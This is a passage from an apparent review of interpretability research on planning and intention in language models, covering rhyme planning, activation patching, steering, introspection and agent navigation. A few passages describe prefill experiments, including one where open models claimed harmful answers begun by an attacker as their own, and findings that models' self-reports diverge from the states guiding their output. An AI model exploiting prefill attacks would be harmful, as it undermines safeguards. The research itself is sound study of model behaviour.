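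Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, distrust probes because a powerful probe can work out things that the model itself has not. They instead compressed groups of internal states into a small set of codes and measured the *mutual information* between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = sum over all a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

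If A and B each have two equally likely values and A always determines B, their mutual information is 1 bit, and if they are independent it is 0. The compression discards a lot of information, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare mutual information estimates only within a task and do not treat them as a measure of planning.

They trained small models on different tasks and measured how much information the states before the first new token contained about the states that later produced each token. For models that continued sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. For models that found a route through a network of numbered points, the early states contained more information about the second point along the way than about the first. The model may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might,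 although the last step of a route is also less uncertain than the first.

Each network of points had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. When a model wrote one correct route, its earlier states still contained more information about the other correct route than about the decoy. With standard training, they contained 7.6 times as much on short routes and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. Mele's distinction between having a plan and intending to carry it out is relevant because these states contained information about a plan that the model never carried out.

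Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, calls a language model's state just before the first token an "intention", without claiming that the model has conscious intentions. Vera trained probes to predict from this state whether three models would answer maths and multiple-choice questions correctly. Some probes did better than chance, but with only 200 questions for each model and test, and tens of thousands of numbers to learn from, many fitted their training questions much better than new ones. One probe was good at predicting whether a Qwen model would answer correctly on a test where step-by-step reasoning had made the model less accurate.

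Predicting whether an answer will be right is different from identifying what the model will write. A student's pulse before an exam might predict whether she passes, but it is not an intention to pass. Vera also defines the state by its position before the first token, so in Searle's terms it could at best be a prior intention. It would need to influence later tokens as well to function as an intention in action.

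### Readable information that nothing uses

Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of why being able to predict a model's future tokens is not enough to show that it plans. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict many future tokens from the model's present state, but writing the sequence requires no planning because each number follows from the one before.

A probe can also learn to predict a word that the model has not yet planned. Suppose the model's state at the end of a line encodes only that the line ended in "stayed". A probe trained on thousands of couplets might learn that the next line is likely to end in "laid" or "played", even if the model doesn't compute rhymes until it reaches the end of that line.

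Or the state may contain the rhyme because of an earlier calculation, even though no later calculation uses it. A probe would give the same result whether or not the model used the state. Finding a readable plan can therefore support only the first of the four conditions for a sustaining state, that it be present during the act.

### The rabbit and the habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace what had led to "rabbit", the researchers used a more readable substitute that they had trained for parts of the model. The substitute breaks the model's internal states into features. Some of the important features represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and were active at the line break, before the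 model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). When they inserted a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the model wrote a line that ended on "green" and didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. It had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

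The words before the ending changed too. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, and "a powerful" suits a habit. The researchers traced the word "like" to the same "rabbit" features at the line break, which had activated features related to comparisons.

To test whether the features at the line break influenced the last word only through the words in between, the researchers kept those words ("His hunger was like a starving") fixed and changed the features. The model's prediction for the last word, originally "rabbit", still changed, so the features had an influence that did not depend on the words in between. The same change at any other position had no effect. This is what we would expect if the model stored its candidates at the line break and later positions read them through the cache.

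The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which does more than remove it and may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. They also found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

Even so, the "rabbit" features largely meet the first three conditions. They are available to later positions throughout the line, changing them changes the ending, and the new ending depends on which word the researchers insert. The researchers did not fully test the second condition, which concerns a change partway through the act, because they changed the features before the second line began. They also did not test whether the model would correct a line that had departed from the plan.

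### Whether the words in between change

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit example into a general test. When a model is about to write a token and one of its features represents a word it will write later, the researchers suppress that feature and let the model continue. They count the model as planning the later word only if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later word, and makes the later word disappear. If the feature matters only when the model is about to write the word, they say the model is improvising.

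Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This is a good rhyme, but none of the model's features passed the test. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, which fits "had to grab", seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit". A reader could not have told from the two couplets which model had planned its ending.

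Nainani and colleagues then tested 60 short programming problems that the same model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In some of the unclear cases, the later word was already in the prompt, and in others the suppression made the model write nonsense. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It also made plans, but not always good ones. On one problem it had features for two formulas, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the features for the incorrect one.

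The requirement that the words in between change is good because it separates preparing for a word from merely expecting it. But one of the researchers' own examples shows a gap in the test. The model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, and later the number "1", which refers to the second item because the program counts from 0. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. But closing the bracket ends the instruction and leaves no place for a "1", so suppressing a feature that affected only the comma could have produced the same result.

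Researchers can check this by forcing the change in the next token without touching the feature, and seeing whether the later word still disappears. Maar and colleagues ran this check on Gemma-3-27B with an arithmetic question in which 4 of 7 keys were lost. The model had to continue from "Now there", and would ordinarily write "are 3". They used *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to an internal state, to push the state at the question mark towards the answer "1". The model then wrote "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they instead inserted "is" without steering, the model never continued with "1". Steering had therefore changed the number directly, not just through the verb. This was one of their most successful examples, and steering changed the number much less often on average.

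### Planning the end of a line but not the way there

Hanna and Ameisen also count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular word later, which they call forward planning. The state must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a state at "Texas" might later cause the model to write "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

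They first tested plans that reach one word ahead. Asked what to call someone who handles financial records, a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest of the five Qwen-3 models in this test, with 14 billion parameters, correctly wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had wrongly written "a". Both interventions had much less effect when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the plan seems to have worked through those features, which represent the choice of article.

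This is backward planning, but producing an article and a noun takes almost as little time as the girl's flick of a marble, so there is very little action for a state to sustain.

Couplets leave more time between planning a word and writing it. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly strong effect given that they rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without steering. The earlier words of the second line often changed too, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones.

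So these models had planned the ending but not the words leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter model did seem to plan a few words ahead in some cases. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method and 23 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that ended in each of ten rhymes and averaged a model's internal states over the lines for each rhyme. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added

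steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

to the state at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model ordinarily wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They then tested whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme. They gave the model that line alone, without its last word, and asked it to supply one. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme for "brick", it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word like "trick" more often than chance, even without the first line. This happened in all 23 models. When completing lines they had written under steering, the models also tended to supply the new rhyme.

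The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they tested whether the preceding words made it more likely, and the steering may have left little room for the words to have an effect. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the preceding words could make the rhyme more likely. Their test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show how far ahead a model prepares, since a choice made one word before the end would be enough to produce the effect.

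The plans were also often vague. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they changed the frequency of either word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Changing the rhyme was easier. These models may plan a rhyme sound first and choose the word later, much as Wilma ran to save the baby before deciding where to stand.

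### Where the rhyme is stored

The model may need no stored plan if it rereads the first line's last word while writing the second line. *Where's the Plan?* tests this by comparing the last word with the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. It first used probes trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200 others. In the largest models of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words that followed. In ordinary prose, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, so the rhyme result does not simply reflect a general ability to predict distant tokens.

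On this evidence, all three families seem to plan their rhymes at the line break. The next experiment used *activation patching*, which replaces an internal state with one from another run. The researchers gave a model a line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at one position with the state from a run where the line ended in "fear". If the model used that state to choose its rhyme, it should now rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, it ended the second line with "someone would appear".

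In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had little effect at any layer, although the researchers had decoded the rhyme there with probes. Patching the rhyme word itself had a strong effect in both models. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the states at every layer at once.

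| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

This is the clearest example of information that researchers can read but the model seems not to use. Someone who saw only the probe results would have concluded that Qwen and Llama had stored a plan, even though the stored information made almost no difference to their output.

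In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work, so something must have carried the rhyme from one position to the other. The researchers looked at *attention heads*, the units within a layer that each bring in information from earlier positions, and found several that attended almost entirely to the rhyme word. They worked out what each head would have added to the line break if the rhyme word alone had changed, and inserted those contributions. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state. The first three heads alone did almost nothing, and randomly chosen heads had no effect.

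The main patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each. The 63 per cent figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. Steering with many more prompts gave the same pattern. *Where's the Plan?* raises the more serious doubt that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when researchers put an unusual state there. The model could ordinarily get the rhyme from another source.

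An experiment by Maar and colleagues bears on this doubt. They stopped later words in Gemma-3-27B from attending to certain earlier positions. The model rhymed badly when they blocked both the last word and the line break, but still rhymed well when they blocked only one of them, though the second line led up to the rhyme slightly less well. Both positions therefore seem to contribute normally, and either can largely make up for the loss of the other.

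Patching the rhyme word, by contrast, is weaker evidence of planning than the high percentages suggest. It often worked in the lowest layers, where a state represents little more than the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" there is much like editing the first line. Much of the steering by Maar and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it worked at the last word in every model but at the line break mainly in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma-3-27B. Most of these models may work out the rhyme again from the first line whenever they need it. If so, they can still write towards the rhyme, but nothing at the line break acts as a stored intention to produce it.

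### States that set a task

A planned word determines how one line ends, but many intentions are to keep doing something, such as answering in French. *Function vectors*, internal states that set a task, are closer to these intentions. If a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "up, down" and then the word "small", a model will probably write "big". Researchers can average the outputs of certain attention heads over many such prompts and add the result to the model's internal state as it processes a prompt with no examples. The model then tends to give opposites there too.

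The Anthropic researchers changed a task in a similar way. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features for opposites that were active just before the answer. When they replaced these with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model answered each question with a synonym in the same language. Its output changed according to the features' content, as the third condition requires, though the researchers had to set the synonym features to about six times their normal strength.

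The model answered with a single word, so this shows that a state can start a task, not that it keeps one going. A longer test could remove the state after a model has given several opposites and check whether the model continues to give them. If it did, the state might still have been an ordinary cause of each earlier answer, because the model could recover the task from the opposites it had already written.

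### Taking the plan away halfway through

Of these experiments, one by Maar and colleagues comes closest to a change in the middle of a line. It used four couplets and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they made a large difference only at certain points in the second line, usually near its end. At one such point, after "And stood for years, enduring", the model favoured "every trick", which would rhyme with "brick". When the researchers replaced the two heads' output at that point alone with their output under steering towards "pain", the model favoured "sun and rain" instead.

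Across the four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering, and in three of them it reversed the model's preference. The earlier words and states were unchanged, so what the model was reading from the first line still affected its preference partway through the second. This is good evidence for the second condition, although the test covered only four couplets and measured the model's preference for the next token. The researchers also chose points where steering was already known to have an effect.

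A fuller test would let the model write half of the second line, then remove the planned ending from the cache before the model continued. Removing only the state at the line break might not be enough, since Gemma-3-27B could rhyme without it. The researchers would also have to remove the rhyme information from the cached states of the first line's last word and of any words in the second line that carried it. If the model then failed to rhyme, it would have been relying on the stored information to complete the line. If it still rhymed, the words already written might have been enough.

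Testing for correction requires a different kind of disturbance, in which the experimenter leaves the plan alone and forces in a word the model did not choose. This is closer to moving the target of someone's reach. Maar and colleagues came close to this test when they wrote "is" into the answer about the keys. The model did not switch to "1" to suit the verb, so something kept it from following the error. But it could have worked out the number again from the question, and it had no chance to repair the sentence.

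A couplet gives the model more room to recover from a changed word. Suppose the model is about to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the experimenter replaces "like" with "as". A model still aiming for "rabbit" could write "as great as any rabbit", while one that had aimed only for the rhyming sound might end on "habit". The experimenter would then repeat the test with the stored plan for "rabbit" removed. If the model ended on "rabbit" just as often, the stored plan would not have caused the recovery.

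## Asking models whether they meant what they said

An experimenter can force a word into a model's text and then ask the model whether it meant to write that word. People can often answer this kind of question about themselves, as Penfield's patients did when the electrode moved their limbs. If a model can too, its answer may depend on an internal state that works something like an intention.

### A word put in the model's mouth

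Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it thought about while reading it. He then wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". Text that someone else inserts as the model's own is called a *prefill*. Next, he asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

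A model could give this reply by rereading the sentence, recomputing what it would have said, and finding "bread" unlikely. Or it could compare "bread" with an earlier state that already represented what it was going to say. Lindsey tested whether earlier states mattered by changing them. He took the model's internal state just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average state for 100 other words, and added the result, a representation of "bread", to the states at the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

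Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The model denied having meant the word less often when he planted a matching concept than when he planted nothing or an unrelated concept. The effect was strongest when he planted the concept at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Planting it during the follow-up question, after the forced word, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

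### A match without a cause

Lindsey had written the word, so the planted state did not cause it, though it came before the word and matched it. The model still called the word intended. Similarly, an unrelated spasm raised Jane's hand before she could raise it. Under causal self-reference, an intention is carried out only if it causes what it represents, so neither Jane nor the model carried out an intention. The model's check seems to detect a match between the state and the word, not a causal link.

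Like Jane's spasm, this is strictly a coincidence, not a case of basic deviance. But a check that fails to detect a missing causal link is unlikely to detect a deviant one. The climber's hand opened as he had intended, so if he checked for a match, he would conclude that he had let go on purpose.

On a more generous reading, the check is sensible, and Lindsey's experiment made it give the wrong answer. A model's words normally come from its own predictions, so if an earlier state represented "bread" and the next word is "bread", that state very probably helped to produce it. People likewise assume that pressing a switch turned on the light, without inspecting the wiring. Their sense of having acted can also be wrong, as it was for Desmurget's patients, who believed they had moved when their muscles had been inactive. Searle's condition concerns what an intention requires, not whether the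 person can tell that the requirement has been met. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting what a model says about its intentions, but it leaves open whether the model has any.

It is also doubtful that the planted state was an intention to say "bread". Lindsey planted it in the sentence, so a model that reread the sentence when questioned might simply have found that "bread" now fit. In a companion experiment, models that could answer freely often named the planted concept, so a state of this kind can produce the word. But in Opus 4.1 this worked best when the concept was planted about two-thirds of the way through the model, and planting it there did not make the model accept a forced word. The states that best produce a word may therefore differ from those that lead a model to claim it.

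### Changing the plan after the answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) separated the match from the cause more cleanly. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is", the model correctly reported a prefill.

They then let the model finish its answer before replacing the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The model now classified the opening as its own. Across five kinds of topic, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four of the topics and 0.16 for the other.

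The researchers also produced the opposite mistake. They let the model choose a food and write the whole answer itself, then put the haggis request into its cache. The model reported that someone had prefilled its answer. This happened with all eight kinds of topic they tried, though not at every point where they made the replacement.

A state that arrives after an answer cannot have caused it, so the verdict followed the match between state and answer in both directions, regardless of what had produced the text. This is consistent with Lindsey's control, in which a concept planted after the word had no effect, because that concept was stored at a later position, while the replacement altered what was stored at positions before the answer. A transformer's cache tracks order by position and has no record of when someone changed an entry.

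One weakness of the replacement is that it changed the request along with any plan. The model may have processed the conversation as if the user had asked about haggis, so an answer about another food would have looked out of place regardless of what the model had planned. A better test would replace only the part of the cache that represents the chosen food.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models respond to departures from a plan even when they aren't asked about them. When an answer began on a topic the model would not have chosen, the model's predictions were less certain, on average, over the next few hundred tokens. Models were also more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. An internal representation of how surprising the latest token was contributed to this certainty, but the model's answers about prefills did not depend on that representation.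 So a model, when asked, may fail to report a departure that has already affected its predictions.

### Other reasons for disowning a text

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that inserted opinions contrary to a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for small independent games over blockbusters. When asked whether it had written the inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 per cent of it, depending on the method of insertion, and it never disowned its own text. It often returned to its usual preference without disowning the inserted text. Changing the style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models disowned it, while changing the opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their own.

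Going back looks like the correction we would expect from a sustaining state, but the model could easily have worked out its preference again, because Wang and colleagues had chosen questions that it answered the same way in all seven wordings.

In longer programming tasks, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting marks as evidence that it had not written a text. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that open models sometimes claimed as their own harmful answers that an attacker had begun for them, and that whether they disowned such answers depended largely on their tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model's denial may therefore be based on the style of the text, the failure of the work or disapproval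 of the content, much as people may judge when they felt an urge partly from what happened afterwards.

Most of the criticism of Lindsey's paper concerns a different experiment, in which he told a model that he might plant a "thought" in it and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection in large open models, but found that these models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post, tested 14 open models and traced the shifts in their yes-or-no answers to their confidence before the planting. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*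 (2025) found such reports narrow and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

However, a model may have information about a planted concept that it doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the internal states of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters registered planted concepts even when the model denied them in its answers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

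These criticisms apply less to the experiment with the forced word. A general push towards "yes", or a mere sign that something was odd, should have had the same effect whether or not the planted concept matched the word.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the model's internal state at each token of the copied sentence matched the direction that represented aquariums. The concept was present throughout the sentence, but much stronger at some tokens than others. It was weaker when he told the model *not* to think about aquariums, though usually still above the level for unrelated words. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to.

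In the older Claude 3 models, the concept was still present in the last layer, where it could influence the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the ordinary level by that layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

Holding a content in this way isn't the same as sustaining an act. A man can think about supper the whole time he is washing up, but that thought doesn't keep him washing. The aquarium state meets the first condition for a sustaining state, presence during the act, but it fails the second because the model would have copied the same sentence without it. One could reply that the model was performing a second act, thinking about aquariums, and that something sustained that act. The most likely candidate is the instruction, which the model could keep reading from the cache at later positions. Removing the instruction from the cache halfway through the sentence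 would test this.

Anthropic's next study looked more closely at such unspoken contents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words a model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of (change in the final layer's state, here or at a later position ÷ small change in this layer's state)

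over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an internal state by J estimates its usual effect on the model's final states, which the researchers then converted into scores for words. They called the contents they found this way the J-space. They compared it to the *global workspace* of a leading theory of consciousness, on which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

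In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the highest-scoring word in many layers was "orange", but in the last few layers it was the rest of "crookedly". When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". So content that doesn't affect the copied sentence can still be used in a calculation.

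An unspoken word in the J-space can also shape the text. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the representation of "fight" for that of "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed as well. "Orange" and "fight" were both unspoken words in the J-space, but only "fight" guided the line. The researchers made the swap at every position, so we can't tell from this example what would have happened if the plan had disappeared halfway.

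### What a model can report and what guides it

Gurnee and colleagues found cases where the state a model reports differs from the one that guides its writing, so asking the model is not always a good way to find a sustaining state. They gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed a question about the passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

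In another test, researchers changed the model's representation of how many characters were in a line. The model then reported 65 characters instead of 46, but it still started a new line in the same place.

The people in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment also steered their hands one way and described the movement another way. But the model still had the Spanish passage in its cache, so it could continue in Spanish by reading those words, without using any state that identified the language.

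Reportable contents also make up only a small part of what the model represents. The J-space accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation. When the researchers swapped only that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest. A plan outside the J-space might therefore guide the text without the model being able to report it.

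Anthropic also published responses from outside researchers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single stream, because separate mechanisms might make different contents available. If so, a model could have a plan that is available for report but not for guiding its text, or the reverse. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open model.

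Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, point out that the brain sustains a content through activity that loops back on itself, which a transformer mostly lacks. They allow that generating one token after another is a kind of loop. They also describe an experiment in which the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either France or some other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to *avoid* France about five times as often. This is a better example of a held content affecting an act than the aquarium example, since the model needed to represent "France" to avoid saying it.

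Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether a model needs the J-space to retain information over time. Anthropic tried a version in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

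## Whether an agent's or robot's plan still governs its acts

Developers increasingly use language models as *agents*, which act on their surroundings over many steps. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a train ticket to Leeds. The model writes a plan to look up the trains, compare the prices and buy the cheapest ticket. To carry out a step, it writes a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that a program runs, for example as a search or a payment. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

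The written plan resembles a distal intention, because it specifies what to do later and the model can reread it at every step. But a written plan to buy the cheapest ticket isn't enough to produce the purchase. Something has to make the model write the payment call when it does, and whatever that is would be the best candidate for a proximal intention. There is little to sustain in the call itself, because the model can't correct it once the program has run it, just as the girl playing marbles can't correct her flick. A sustaining state would have to operate during the reasoning that leads up to a call, or across a series of calls.

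### A map and a route

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent's behaviour and its internal states together. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid with walls to reach a goal, one square at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then named a direction.

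The model chose worse moves on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on familiar layouts. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. This is a little like Lhermitte's patient putting on a second pair of glasses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

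They then trained probes to decode a map of the grid, square by square, from the model's internal states just before it reasoned. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. An agent that makes such a move may be pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map. However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87 per cent against 82.5), so the decoded map is only a rough guide to whatever the model was using.

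Another decoder was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from states before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent from states after it. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the earlier states, though it got five in a row right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The experiment does not establish that reasoning turned a rough distal intention into a sharper proximal one, because a decoder that can recover a map might work out the likely route for itself. Arghal and colleagues reduced this risk by making the decoder predict all ten moves at once, and a larger decoder did no better overall. The bigger problem is that replacing the states at a single layer did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the states were replaced at all layers together, and only at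 the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the model's states contain a route, but very little that this route guides the moves.

### When the choice of a move settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. At each step the model received the current grid but no record of its earlier moves, so no written plan could carry over. They studied how the model arrives at a single move, which is where a proximal intention would occur.

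Researchers cut the model's reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, added a phrase that forced an immediate answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four directions. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only points before the model had named any direction as a possible move.

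Okcu and colleagues consider the model committed once its preferred move stops changing for good. On average, the preference changed six times before this point, which typically came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an identifiable conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled before that conclusion appeared, typically 523 tokens earlier.

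"Commitment" is a strong word for the last change in the model's preference. The researchers can identify that point only in hindsight, and a preference that drifted at random would also have a last change. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9 per cent chance that its preference would change again. A forced answer also shows only which way the model leans when interrupted. A man still wondering whether to resign could answer if his wife demanded it, but Mele would not say that he had settled the matter.

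The "belief-action gap" of the title measures how far a move falls short of the best one, given what the agent seems to believe and value:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Probes estimate the agent's beliefs, and a statistical model infers its values from its past moves. In the paper's invented example, going up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 real decisions, the gap averaged 0.47 when the agent had to answer without reasoning and 0.27 when it could reason first. But the probes identified the agent's exact square only 13 per cent of the time after reasoning, down from 35 per cent before it. The moves apparently became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, though those beliefs did not become more precise. The size of the improvement is doubtful because the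 inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The study doesn't report how often, overall, the model's action differed from its stated reasoning. The clearest examples are three moves into walls. When the researchers asked separately about the direction the model had chosen, it correctly answered that a wall was in the way. They also found 161 points at which the model's preference changed from a good move to a worse one. At 66 of these, it answered all six questions about its situation correctly both before and after the change. Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose.

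### Changing the words and changing the states

To find out what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues first changed the text by combining the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had moved differently. When forced to answer, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid.

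Adding a single sentence could also change the model's forced answer. The sentence claimed that, on checking the grid again, the model's second-ranked move was the correct one. This always changed the answer when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and still did so 62.5 per cent of the time when it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the answer in about 10 per cent of cases. Added words can therefore redirect a choice, but this does not prove that the model's own words had been sustaining the original one.

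Changing internal states had much less effect. The researchers changed the states at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning before the forced answer, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering these states towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as steering in a random direction. Replacing the states at all 12 tokens with those from a decision that favoured another move had more effect. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 25 per cent of cases and produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent.

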